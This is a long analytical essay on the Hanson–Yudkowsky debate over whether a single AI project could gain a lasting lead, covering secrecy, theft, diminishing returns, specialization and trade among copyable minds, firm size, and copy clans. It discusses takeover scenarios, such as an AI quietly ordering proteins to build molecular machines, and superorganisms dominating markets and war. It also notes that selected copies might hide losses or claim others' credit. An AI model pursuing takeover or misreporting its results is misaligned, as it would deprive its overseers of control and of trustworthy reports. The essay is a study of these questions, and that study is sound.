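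Even a 16-fold advantage doesn't amount to control of the world. If abilities can be added up, a leader 16 times as capable as each of 16 rivals is only as capable as all of them together. Hanson measures ability as something like the capacity to produce economic value, which can be added up. Yudkowsky thinks adding up minds is misleading. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do what one human can. Whether Hanson or Yudkowsky is right depends on the task. Adding up works for bricklaying, where a thousand average workers can build more than the best bricklayer in the world, but a thousand average mathematicians might never find a proof that one brilliant mathematician could.

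### Secrecy, theft, copying and suppliers

Whether a lead shrinks as growth speeds up depends on what rivals must do to catch up. Secrecy favours Yudkowsky's case, at least for a time, because rivals must rediscover the methods a project hides. But a firm that follows UberTool's plan and sells nothing must pay for its computers from savings and learns nothing from customers. A firm that sells access to its AI can keep the program secret, but it still shows everyone what is possible.

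*Theft* can remove most of a lead in a day. If the leader's ability doubles every month and a rival steals its files every six months, the rival falls up to 64 times behind before each theft lets it catch up. But the rival needs enough hardware to run what it steals, and a leader whose AI is also good at computer security may become harder to steal from as its lead grows.

Legal copying could favour either the leader or its rivals. If AI does the work of copying, rivals also copy faster as their systems improve, and leads shrink roughly as Hanson assumes. If rivals must wait for new data centres, permits or trained staff, those waits last about as long as before while the leader's ability keeps doubling. Rivals also have to copy with weaker AI than the leader's.

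*Shared suppliers* mostly favour Hanson's case. If every project buys chips from the same manufacturer, better chips help all of them, and the manufacturer keeps part of the gain. Hanson pointed out that an AI which depended on large, distant factories would find it harder to secretly build the equipment for a takeover. Yudkowsky thought it could order a few proteins by post from a laboratory to build molecular machines with. Hanson doubted that a week-old AI would know enough to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. But a supplier can widen a project's lead by selling it most of its chips.

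### Diminishing returns and limits on computing power

In a foom driven by software alone, the leading project would not have to wait for suppliers. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could continue for long. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find and that a process can move no faster than its slowest necessary part. For example, he cites economists who found that the chip industry came to need more than 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going as it did in the early 1970s.

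That is clear evidence of diminishing returns, but it does not settle whether growth would explode. The number of researchers rose 18-fold while the number of components on a chip rose more than a million-fold. If the researchers had been artificial, their number could have risen in proportion to the power of the chips, giving the industry far more of them than it needed. But the industry also needed factories, materials and many rounds of testing, which faster thinking would have sped up much less.

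Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI software in a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought. They asked whether AIs doing the research could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research, and more efficient software means proportionally more AI researchers, then progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Based on past efficiency gains, they thought r could well be above 1, but the estimates are very uncertain.

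AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a project takes ten months, nine for thinking and programming and one for running experiments. If AI does the thinking and programming a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over a month, so it speeds up less than tenfold. AI researchers might partly overcome this limit by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. Where the limit holds, the project with the most chips has an advantage over the one with the cleverest software. That makes a takeover by a tiny project less likely, but not a takeover by one of the largest companies.

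### Whose predictions came closer

Later events could test some of the debate's predictions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about fifteen years after the debate, scores Hanson slightly ahead.

Yudkowsky did better than Hanson on two clear points. He expected AI to arrive before emulations, and he dismissed Cyc, Lenat's attempt to build an AI by entering facts about the world by hand. Hanson had considered Cyc promising, but modern language models do not need its facts.

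The reviewer concedes three points to Hanson that bear more directly on whether leads last. The first is that AI designs have converged. Most leading systems use the transformer, a type of neural network, and an improvement to it can help with language, speech and images. The second is that developers routinely reuse parts of one trained network in another. One reader objected that two language models can still exchange what they know only by training on each other's output. Another was surprised by how much developers throw away when they train a new model. Both are fair criticisms of the second point, but a rival can catch up without direct exchange between models if its engineers can learn the leader's methods.

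Hanson's third point concerns computing power. In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's if someone knew how to write it. But since 2012, when a network called AlexNet showed how much graphics chips could improve image recognition, progress has depended on ever larger amounts of computing power, which a secret project in a basement cannot easily get. A reader who agreed about computing still thought Yudkowsky had clearly been right on another point, because AI systems had become more general and arrived sooner than Hanson expected.

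The evidence is mixed on whether AI needs accumulated human knowledge. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level in days without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that accumulated human skill would be little protection. Hanson called it weak evidence, because he had never denied that a narrow tool could improve quickly. Language models learn from much of what people have written, as Hanson would have expected. The reviewer also counts programs that play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 in Hanson's favour because they needed human examples to start from. The StarCraft program did, but the Dota program learned by playing against itself.

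In 2011 Yudkowsky estimated that about ten major insights separated existing AI from human-level AI. The reviewer thinks progress since then has looked more like Hanson's many small steps, and cites a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that GPT-4 improved on its predecessor through a hundred little things.

These results mostly come from a period in which human researchers did the improving, so they are much better evidence about how AI develops before self-improvement than after it starts. The same is true of the competition among AI companies. Different companies have had the best model at different times, and models that anyone can download have usually been about a year or less behind the best private ones. When ability doubles every year, a project one year behind is half as capable as the leader. If ability doubled every month and the project remained a year behind, the leader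 would be about 4,000 times as capable.

Yudkowsky thought it unlikely, though possible, that programmers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability without the AI doing much to improve itself. He said this would be "a hit against me to some degree", and something like it has happened on many tasks. He ruled out programmers pushing such an AI past the smartest humans while it still didn't understand its own workings well enough to start an intelligence explosion. AI systems now do a growing part of the programming at the companies that develop them, so that prediction may be tested fairly soon.

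## Why minds that can be copied might still specialize and trade

People trade largely because they are good at different things. A baker pays a dentist to fix her teeth, the dentist buys bread, and both would be much poorer if they had to provide everything for themselves. Hanson expects artificial minds to depend on each other in a similar way, which would make it hard for any one of them to dominate the rest. But unlike people, these minds could be copied, which changes the reasons to specialize and to trade.

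### Paying for training once

Every new surgeon has to go through medical school, but the owner of a software mind pays to train it only once. Each further copy costs only the hardware and energy to run it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Train once, deploy many*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of graphics chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen.

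Suppose a narrow skill lets a mind produce 30 per cent more per hour, but learning it takes 300 hours that could have gone to ordinary work. Each hour of specialized work adds as much output as 0.3 ordinary hours, so the skill makes up for the training after 1,000 hours of use. If a firm needs the skill for only 20 hours a year, an employee who learned it for that firm alone would take 50 years to reach that point. But if 500 firms each need it for 20 hours a year, copies of one trained mind can do all 10,000 hours of work and make up for the training in about five weeks. Five people working full time could meet the same demand, but each would have to train separately, for a total of 1,500 hours. With copying, even a skill that adds only 3 per cent would make up for its training within a year.

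Green, Le Goues and Brown measured something close to this break-even point in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026). They studied SAT, a type of logic problem in which a program must find values that make a formula true or prove that none exist. Engineers use SAT to check circuits and software, and most rely on general-purpose solvers. The researchers had an AI coding agent write a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas. The agent could study 80 per cent of the formulas in a family, and the researchers tested its solver on the rest. The specialized solvers were faster than the best of four recent competition winners on 121 families, and about five times faster on average across all 189. Each cost an average of $37 and took an hour and a half to write. In simulations, writing a specialized solver was the best plan for most families once there were more than about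 2,000 formulas to solve.

SAT is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check each answer, so nobody has to trust the new program. Few jobs are like that, but the experiment shows how low the cost of a specialist program can fall when other software writes it.

Copying also favours large owners. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that doubling the available computing power more than doubles output, because the owner can run twice as many copies and train the model further, so that each copy needs less computing power. If the extra training gets 20 per cent more work out of each chip with every doubling, twice the chips give 2.4 times the output, and eight times the chips give nearly 14 times. If ten firms each train a mind for the same skill, they also pay for the same training ten times. So the economics that makes narrow skills worth learning may leave only one or two suppliers of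 each.

### What limits the division of labour

Adam Smith held that the size of the market limits how finely people divide their work. A piano tuner, for example, can find enough work in a city but not in a village. If that were the only limit, copying would push specialization to an extreme, since copies of one mind could serve the whole world at once.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, two economists at the University of Chicago, thought that other limits usually matter more. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, emphasize the cost of combining specialists' work. As a team grows, each member gets a smaller share of the product and has more reason to shirk. Anyone whose task is essential can hold out for more pay, and there are more chances for misunderstandings. In their model, net output per member is

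y = B(H, n) − C(n)

Here n is the size of the team, H is general knowledge, B is what each member produces and C is each member's share of the coordination costs. Both B and C rise with n. The team is at its best size when one more member would add as much to C as to B.

Suppose each member of a team of n produces B = 10√n and loses C = n/2 to coordination. Someone working alone nets 9.5. In a team of 100, each member produces 100, loses 50 and nets 50, and members of any larger team net less. If coordination takes half as much at every team size, the best team has 400 members, who net 100 each.

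Copies of one mind might have much lower coordination costs than strangers if they share goals and trust each other. Becker and Murphy make a similar point about traditional families, in which affection made it easier to divide labour extensively. By this theory, copies should divide their work more finely than people do.

Coordinating specialized minds would still take some effort. Most paediatricians treat all childhood illnesses, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would otherwise have to visit several specialists. An owner of many specialized minds likewise needs a way to decide which one should get each task.

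Becker and Murphy also expect specialization to increase as knowledge grows. At most 15 per cent of American doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75 per cent by the late twentieth. But this happened partly because nobody can learn all of medicine in one lifetime, and a mind that could would have less reason to specialize.

### Comparative advantage among copies

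Two traders can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose mind A can write 6 programs or 3 contracts an hour, while mind B can write 2 programs or 2 contracts. A gives up two programs for each contract it writes and B gives up only one, so B has a comparative advantage in contracts.

| Arrangement | Programs | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Each divides its time equally between the two jobs | 40 | 25 |
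| B writes only contracts, and A writes the other five | 50 | 25 |
| A second copy of A replaces B | 70 | 25 |

In the second arrangement, if B sells A ten contracts for 15 programs, each has as many contracts as before and five more programs.

The last row shows why this may not protect weaker minds. If B runs on hardware that could run a copy of A, the hardware's owner does better by replacing B with A. The usual argument for comparative advantage assumes that nobody can turn the weaker trader into another copy of the stronger one. B can still avoid replacement if it needs sufficiently less hardware than A. If it needs half as much, two copies of B can run on the hardware that one A needs, and together they write four contracts an hour while A writes three.

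Two identical copies of A have no comparative advantage over each other. If both divide their time equally between the jobs, they write 60 programs and 30 contracts in ten hours. If one writes only programs and the other only contracts, the total is the same. They gain from specializing only when training or experience makes them different. Becker and Murphy likewise assume that people are identical at birth and that almost all differences in skill come from specialization.

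If one copy of A takes the training described earlier and then writes 39 contracts in ten hours instead of 30, specializing becomes worthwhile. But if the trained copy can still program as well as before, the owner can replace both minds with copies of the trained one, and the comparative advantage disappears again. Copies will stay specialized only if keeping both skills in one mind has a drawback. Learning one skill might weaken another, or a mind with more skills might need more hardware.

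Ems would have reason to specialize because they learn as people do. An em that has spent thirty subjective years on tax law cannot download what another copy learned in thirty years of surgery. It is much less clear that trained AI has the same limits.

### The case for interdependence

In the essay *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) claims that people who think about the distant future tend to imagine things as far too self-sufficient. He suspects this is because human minds evolved in small tribes that produced nearly everything they used. Since then, people have become rich by depending on strangers. Goods now travel long distances, as do their parts and materials, because the gains from specialization far outweigh the cost of transport.

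One of his examples is a hypothetical small factory that could make almost anything, including copies of itself, by placing atoms precisely. He estimated that the economy spent about 15 per cent of its output on manufacturing and only 5 per cent on the physical capital used in it. Precise control of atoms could make only that capital cheap. To replace the worldwide network of plants and suppliers, engineers would also have to automate quality control, waste disposal and error correction, all inside one device.

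Hanson made the same objection to a single, broadly capable AI. In 1999, small pieces of software were easy to copy but hard to adapt to new circumstances, so businesses used people for tasks that needed common sense. He expected software to become collectively much smarter than humans long before any single module could pass for a human in conversation. This forecast has done badly, because single language models can now converse like people on almost any subject, although software as a whole cannot yet do everything that people can.

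Hanson's broader point still holds, because a general mind need not be self-sufficient. A language model can answer questions about law, medicine and plumbing, but its developer still needs chips, electricity and text that other people produced. When Hanson posted parts of the essay during his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, a reader of Overcoming Bias replied that isolation was not the real danger. A company like Google can take what it needs from the rest of the world while keeping its best tools private, much as Hanson's imaginary UberTool planned to.

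In *The Age of Em*, people with complementary jobs depend on one another, and employers copy them as whole teams. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects the same of AI workers in *What fully automated firms will look like*. Once a small team has proved itself, a firm could put copies of it to work on a thousand projects at once.

Hanson had criticized Eric Drexler's early writing on self-copying factories, but Drexler came to a rather similar view of AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposes picturing advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services" rather than as a single mind pursuing its own goals. Rohin Shah (2019) summarizes this as a vast number of AI services, each built for a limited task such as translation or medical diagnosis.

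The slides for Drexler's talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) argue that AI research and development consists of tasks that AI can automate, so AI research will increasingly improve itself. The result is a technology that can develop a new service for any task people want done. Drexler argues that this ability itself counts as general intelligence, although no single system has to be able to do everything. In his EA Global talk (2018), he described agents as useful products of this technology but not central to it.

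Drexler's scheme describes how the work might be organized but leaves open who would own the services. A thousand companies could each offer one service, or one company could offer them all.

### One mind that learns every trade

Even that much specialization might be unnecessary if one general model could learn every skill. Patel writes that AIs "can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh*, 2025). Distilling a model means training another, usually smaller, model on its output, and merging two models means combining their internal numbers into a single model.

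Suppose a thousand copies each spend 300 hours learning a different trade. If their owner can easily combine what they have learned, every copy knows all thousand trades after the next update. The copies would still do different jobs on a given day, but any copy could do any other copy's job.

Combining what different copies learn takes deliberate work with present methods. What one copy learns during a task stays in its notes or records until the developer trains a model on them, and combining models can have side effects. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) gave small models extra training on German medical text, then used merging to restore their ability to follow instructions. This worked, but the models became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

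The SAT experiment also supports the case for generalists. One general model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote all the specialist solvers. And when Green and colleagues combined more than a hundred early specialists into one general-purpose solver, it won the SAT track of a 2026 competition. Nearly all of their later specialists check whether a formula has the structure they were built for, so a larger program could pass each formula to the right specialist, and customers would see one general product.

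### Specialized models against general ones

Tests of specialized AI seem to contradict each other, partly because they compare different things. Some compare a model with its own specialized version, and others compare specialized models with the best general models available. Taking price into account can also change the results.

Extra training in a field usually makes a model better at it. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks and scored them by how often they beat other models. On tasks with checkable answers, five of the six medical models did better than the general models they came from. Medical training raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, from 0.461 to 0.502. Doll and colleagues found that medical training made a small model win about 3.5 times as often against a general model more than three times its size.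 But extra training can also do harm. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medically trained version of Llama 3.1 8B did worse than the general version on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident.

The best general models still tend to beat the specialists. In *Medmarks*, the top general model scored 0.663 on the checkable tasks and the top medical model scored 0.598. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2 per cent, well ahead of every medical model. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests reasoning from experimental evidence, four science models averaged 25.0 per cent and 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent. According to the study, this comparison does not isolate the effect of specialization, because the models also differ in size and training. One exception is *MEDSYN* (2026), in which medical models diagnosed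 64.1 per cent of heart and lung cases correctly, compared with 60.0 per cent for the leading companies' general models.

The case for specialists is stronger when price matters. *Exstill* (2026) cites estimates by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that small models could handle 40 to 70 per cent of the requests that three AI agent systems send to large ones. If all requests cost the same at first, switching those requests to small models would cut the total bill by 36 to 68 per cent. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) describes a small model for analysing ship movements that reduces an estimated annual cost of $2.19 million to $8,400. The model's accuracy is 75 per cent, which would be too low for many jobs.

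Choosing among general models saves much less. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that no leading model is best at everything, yet sending each task to the cheapest model within one point of the best cost 95 per cent as much as always using the best.

At present, a large general model can do most jobs better than a specialist, but a small specialist can do many routine jobs more cheaply. This resembles the example in which B stays in use only because it needs less hardware. It is some evidence that different kinds of AI will keep working side by side, but it is no reason for them to have different owners.

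### Teams against single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several AI agents do better than one when they divide a task. It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same tools and a similar computing budget.

On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average score by 81 per cent, from 0.349 to 0.631, because its members could research different sources at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, the worst by 70 per cent. One agent can craft an object there in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and making the object. A team spent much of its budget on messages about who should do what, which is the kind of coordination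 cost that Becker and Murphy described.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45 per cent of the tasks. They offer this as a rule of thumb, and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak. If it holds, teams will become less useful as models improve. One of the six task sets, WorkBench, consists of common office tasks. According to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), the best model completed 31.3 per cent of them in early 2023 and 97.7 per cent in mid-2026, so a team could now add at most 2.3 points.

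Teams did worse in a newer test, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), which ran about 7,950 simulated conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers. Either one agent did the whole job, or three agents built from the same model shared it. One of the three planned and talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on company policy. The team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. Without a spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that models produce. However, Yang and Shi report that, because of a flaw in their design, the planning agent could not see the descriptions of the database tools. About three-quarters of its orders to change records were not carried out exactly as written. A better-designed team might have done considerably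 better.

These experiments mostly test whether dividing a task helps agents with similar abilities. They provide little evidence about agents that have different training or confidential information and so would have more to offer each other.

### Specialists who all work for one owner

Suppose a thousand minds are each the best in the world at one job. One company could own them all and tell them which tasks to do for each other, or a thousand companies could own one each and trade at market prices. The jobs and the total output could be the same either way, but a single owner could dictate to everyone, whereas separate owners could each refuse to deal.

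In Becker and Murphy's theory, the "team" that divides up work can be a single firm or many firms linked by contracts. They also apply the theory to worker honeybees, which divide their work by age without buying or selling anything, and do so less in smaller colonies. Patel imagines a future Google in which copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. Each copy could become an expert on a different product while all of them pursued the same goals.

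Specialization therefore leads to independent traders only under further conditions. Most importantly, different parties must own the minds, or the hardware and data that the minds need, and must be able to keep what they earn. The owners must also have different goals. If two owners wanted exactly the same things, each would hand over its resources whenever the other could use them better, and any prices between them would only be a way to keep accounts.

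*Private information* is a reason to leave decisions to many agents. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that useful knowledge is scattered among many people, and that prices let them coordinate without anyone collecting it all. An AI agent that has worked in one hospital for a year may know things that no other copy does. But a single owner of many copies could let each one decide for itself, and copies with the same goals would have no reason to hide what they know. Private information keeps traders independent mainly when whoever holds it can refuse to share it, as when a hospital keeps its records from the company that supplies its AI.

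Even separately owned specialists might have little bargaining power. Hanson's argument from interdependence works best when a trading partner is expensive to replace. A supplier of SAT solvers gains little by threatening to withdraw if its customer can get a replacement in ninety minutes for $37. Someone who owns a chip factory, a power station or data that nobody else has can make a much more serious threat. If one owner controlled all of these, the others would have to accept its terms, however specialized they were.

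## What limits the size of firms and groups of copies

Even a company that could own every specialist in the world might find it cheaper to buy some of their work from others. Economists still start from the explanation that the British economist Ronald Coase gave in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Coase noticed that textbooks described prices as directing all production, although a worker who moves to another department usually does so because a manager told him to. Firms wouldn't need managers if prices worked as well as the textbooks implied.

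His answer was that using a market takes time and money. Buyers have to find out prices, bargain and write a contract for each deal, and they often cannot say what they will need from a supplier next year. An employer avoids much of this with a single contract, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and writing and enforcing agreements.

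To explain why one big firm doesn't do everything, Coase argued that as a firm grows, each further task costs more to organize and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. The firm may also have to pay more for staff, since some people would rather run a small business than a department of a large one. It therefore grows until organizing one more task inside costs as much as buying it on the market or leaving it to another firm.

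Suppose arranging to buy each task from outside costs a firm $10, while managing the first task inside costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. The firm will do 1,000 tasks itself and buy the rest. If AI managers cut the inside costs to a tenth, it will do 10,000. But if AI agents also find suppliers and negotiate contracts at a tenth of the old cost, the firm will go back to doing 1,000. Coase made the same point about the telephone, which could make firms larger or smaller depending on which of the two costs it reduced more.

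The limit on a firm's size disappears only if the cost of managing each additional task stops rising as the firm grows. If managing the millionth task cost no more than managing the first, and less than contracting it out, the firm would take over everything. Copies that are cheap to manage would therefore remove the limit only if they stayed cheap to manage in any number.

### Which human limits copying removes

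*Employees' own interests* are the limit on firm size that copying seems most likely to remove. A human manager may hide a mistake, enlarge a department to gain status, or take secrets to a competitor. Economists call this conflict between an employer and the people who act for it the principal-agent problem, and firms spend heavily on supervision, bonuses and audits to control it. A copy that wanted exactly what the owner wanted would need none of these measures.

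*Slow communication* would also limit firms less. People convey a few words a second and often misunderstand each other. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel expects AI workers to exchange their internal representations directly, with almost no miscommunication. Distance would still cause delays, which would seem longer to faster minds.

*Information also gets lost on its way up a hierarchy.* If each manager oversees ten people, a firm with 100,000 workers needs five levels of management. If each level passes on 80 per cent of what matters, about a third reaches the top. If copies passed on 99 per cent at each level, 95 per cent would reach the top. With a billion workers and nine levels, 91 per cent still would.

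Someone at the top must make sense of information from across the firm, and no human chief executive can follow every product and customer of a company like Google. Patel imagines a central AI that learns from everything its copies see, and he thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year running it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model how much this capacity matters. In their model, N local managers each run a branch, and a headquarters can process information from only K branches at once. Joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ. A manager working without headquarters would get only a fraction α of the ordinary return. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

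λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

When α = 0.2 and headquarters can process only 20 of a chain's 100 branches, joint direction must make effort about six times as productive before central ownership is sure to be worthwhile. If headquarters can process all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough.

The model represents the scattered knowledge Hayek described as information that only the local manager can hold. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI will turn much of this into data that headquarters can use. Simpler software has already done this in places. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

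In this model, local ownership helps because it rewards managers for effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what a neighbourhood likes to eat. Copies that shared the owner's goals would make this effort without the reward, so even this advantage would disappear unless their goals later diverged from the owner's.

Copying does less to prevent the mistakes that Coase mentioned, because loyal, well-informed copies can all make the same mistake. Patel, drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that a firm's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses now provide. A firm that is too large may drift away from what customers want, and if it owned the whole economy, it would have no competitors' prices to compare its costs with. Patel therefore doesn't think a single giant firm is inevitable, although he expects firms to become much larger.

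### The case for very large units

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) made the first detailed case that copies would form superorganisms. It defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Such a group could make all its spurs (copies for a single short task) from an em saved at its most alert. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks of less than an hour, since human workers spend much of their time tired, bored or distracted. The group could also teach a million copies, each in a slightly different way, make the next generation from the one that learned best, and delete the rest, though ems who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

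Even a small productivity advantage could let superorganisms take over an unregulated market. Suppose ordinary ems earn 2 an hour and pay 2 an hour for hardware. If the members of a superorganism produce 10 per cent more, they can pay up to 2.20. As they multiply, they bid up the price of hardware until ordinary ems can no longer afford to run.

Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90 per cent of its own population in the retaliation. Ordinary ems would be horrified at a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism would see the loss as like any other deletion and could replace the members on hardware it had captured. He thinks market and military competition together would favour superorganisms unless a singleton prevented it. Police made of identical, loyal copies would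 also make a singleton easier to establish.

Hardly anyone today would agree to such a life, but the argument depends on only a few people agreeing. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death.

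Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, extended the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any intellectual job a person can. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) notes that large companies already have an advantage because they spread fixed costs over more customers and because each user of a network makes it more useful to the others. He argues that companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. If all the workers were AGIs loyal to the chief executive, most of that cost would disappear.

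He adds that monopolies in different industries could gain by merging. Suppose a monopolist makes chips for $2 each and sells them to another monopolist, which uses each chip to provide one unit of AI service. If the price of the service is $10 minus $1 for each unit sold, the chip maker profits most by charging $6 per chip. The second company then sells 2 units at $8, and the two firms make a combined profit of $12. If they merge, the chips cost the new firm only $2 each, so it profits most by selling 4 units at $6, which lowers the price for customers and raises the total profit to $16.

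Ordinary companies can also make this gain, but internal coordination costs limit how often it is worthwhile. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI should not run the entire economy. He expects some governments to notice this, put all their country's productive resources under one AGI, and outcompete countries that don't.

Patel adds that firms could reproduce. A successful company today can't produce a hundred equally good companies, because its people can't be in two places at once. An AI firm could copy its whole staff, give each copy $100 million and send it into a new industry. The best firms would then spread much as successful organisms do. Patel says he is only 25 per cent sure that AI firms will work roughly as he describes.

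Shulman, Dai and Patel all rely on the premise that copies will trust each other and keep the same goals. Shulman argues for it, Dai assumes AGIs that do what a particular person wants, and Patel simply says that a company staffed by copies would have no principal-agent problem. If the premise is false, a company of a billion copies would have the same problems as a company of a billion people.

### Whether copies keep the same goals

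Two minds with identical goals can still be rivals. If a woman who wants to be rich copies herself, each of the two will want the money for herself. A reader who commented on Hanson's answer to Shulman pointed out that ems who all believed the individual comes first would make a poor superorganism. Shulman's partial reply is that an em who is about to become two people, and cares equally about both, should want them to care equally about each other. This gives her a reason to change her own motives before she makes the copy.

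Copies' goals may also drift apart after copying. If one copy spends years negotiating with suppliers while another designs factories, they may come to value different things. Even rare changes matter in a large clan. If one copy in a million turned against the clan each year, a clan of a billion would produce a thousand traitors a year, each knowing in detail how the others think.

Shulman's remedy is to test the original thoroughly and delete every copy before it has time to change. But deleting a copy also deletes its experience. If a worker's output rises by 2 per cent with each month in a job, a worker with two years' experience produces 61 per cent more than a beginner. A clan that replaced everyone monthly would lose nearly all of that gain.

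The clan could instead test the experienced worker's loyalty and make the next copies from her. But a thousand different jobs would then need a thousand templates, each of which might have drifted. Hanson raised this objection in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias, 2011). He doubted that anyone could easily merge ems that had adapted to different tasks. The single em that was best on average might be much worse at each task than that task's best specialist.

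Hanson also questions whether a mind's values are a small, separate part that can be held fixed while the rest learns. In nature and in human organizations, he sees small units sharing values strongly and large ones much less. The parts of one brain share more than the members of a family do, and a team shares more than a nation. He concedes that copies who do similar work could coordinate somewhat more easily. He expects this to make organizations a bit larger than today's, but sees no reason to expect one that includes everybody.

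Dai accepts part of this for ems. He thinks an em superorganism faces a tradeoff between shared values and having the best em for each job, so it probably could not grow as large as an AGI one. He says copies of an AGI could "probably" specialize without changing their goals. That is plausible if developers can control what training changes, but nobody has shown that they can do this reliably. Researchers can already test how instances of one AI model treat each other, which is not yet possible with ems.

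Incentives inside the firm could also divide the copies. Commenting on Dai's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that when he worked in large companies, he shared their goals but found their plans too large and complicated to understand. Dai replied that a giant AGI firm could run its divisions almost like separate companies, each with its own accounts, and close those that lost money. Shah pointed out that a division with no outside rivals has nothing to compare itself with, though he came to agree that conflicting interests are the larger problem in human firms.

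Dai's solution may bring back the conflict it was meant to avoid. Patel likewise suggests that an AI firm might give more money and computing power to the departments that perform best. If copies in successful departments multiply and copies in failing ones disappear, the firm selects for whatever makes a department look successful, which could include hiding losses or claiming credit for other departments' work. The firm can reduce this danger by judging departments less strictly, but it then learns less about which ones waste resources. Copies whose goals never changed would report their failures honestly, so the size of the problem depends on how well the firm can prevent such changes.

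Hanson also thinks ems could get most of Shulman's gains without sharing values. Before an em is copied, it can agree to the terms of each copy's life, including that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for hardware. Ems need courts anyway to protect them from theft by other clans, and applying the same rules within a clan would cost little. This is a good reply as long as the courts work. Shulman's superorganisms have the greatest advantage where courts are weak, for example in war or in protecting valuable software from piracy.

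### Family clans and copy clans

Hanson gives a historical reason for doubt in *Cooperate or Specialize*, another post on Overcoming Bias. Farming societies relied heavily on family clans, whose members lived and worked together for generations and had strong reasons to help each other. Industry needed people to change jobs, move to cities and deal fairly with strangers. Clans discouraged this, and their members gave jobs to relatives instead of to the best candidates. Industrial societies therefore suppressed strong clans. They lost some cooperation but gained more from flexibility and matching people to suitable work.

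He expects ems to make the same choice. Copies have even stronger reasons than cousins to favour each other, so em firms and cities would watch closely for clan nepotism and avoid depending on any one clan.

The advantage of better matching can be large. Suppose a thousand clans differ at random in their aptitude for each job, and each standard deviation of aptitude adds 10 per cent to output. For a typical job, the best clan is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, so a firm that hires from all of them produces about 32 per cent more than one staffed by a single average clan. The single-clan firm does better only if its members' trust in each other saves more than that. A clan that is exceptionally good at everything would give up less output by working alone, and Hanson expects employers to copy exceptional people.

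One reader of Overcoming Bias objected to the comparison and suggested that nepotism depends on human minds having evolved to help relatives. Copies could share a goal such as maximizing the clan's profit, and would then hire an outsider whenever the outsider was better. This objection is stronger for AI agents than for ems, which would presumably keep many human habits.

Another reader thought engineers might separate a mind's goals from its skills. Bacteria reproduce by copying, but they can also pick up useful genes, such as genes for antibiotic resistance, from unrelated bacteria. A clan of AI agents might likewise keep its own goals while buying skills from other clans, and it would then lose little from poor matching. Hanson's comparison fails if goals and skills can be separated this way, but his doubts about whether values are separable apply here too.

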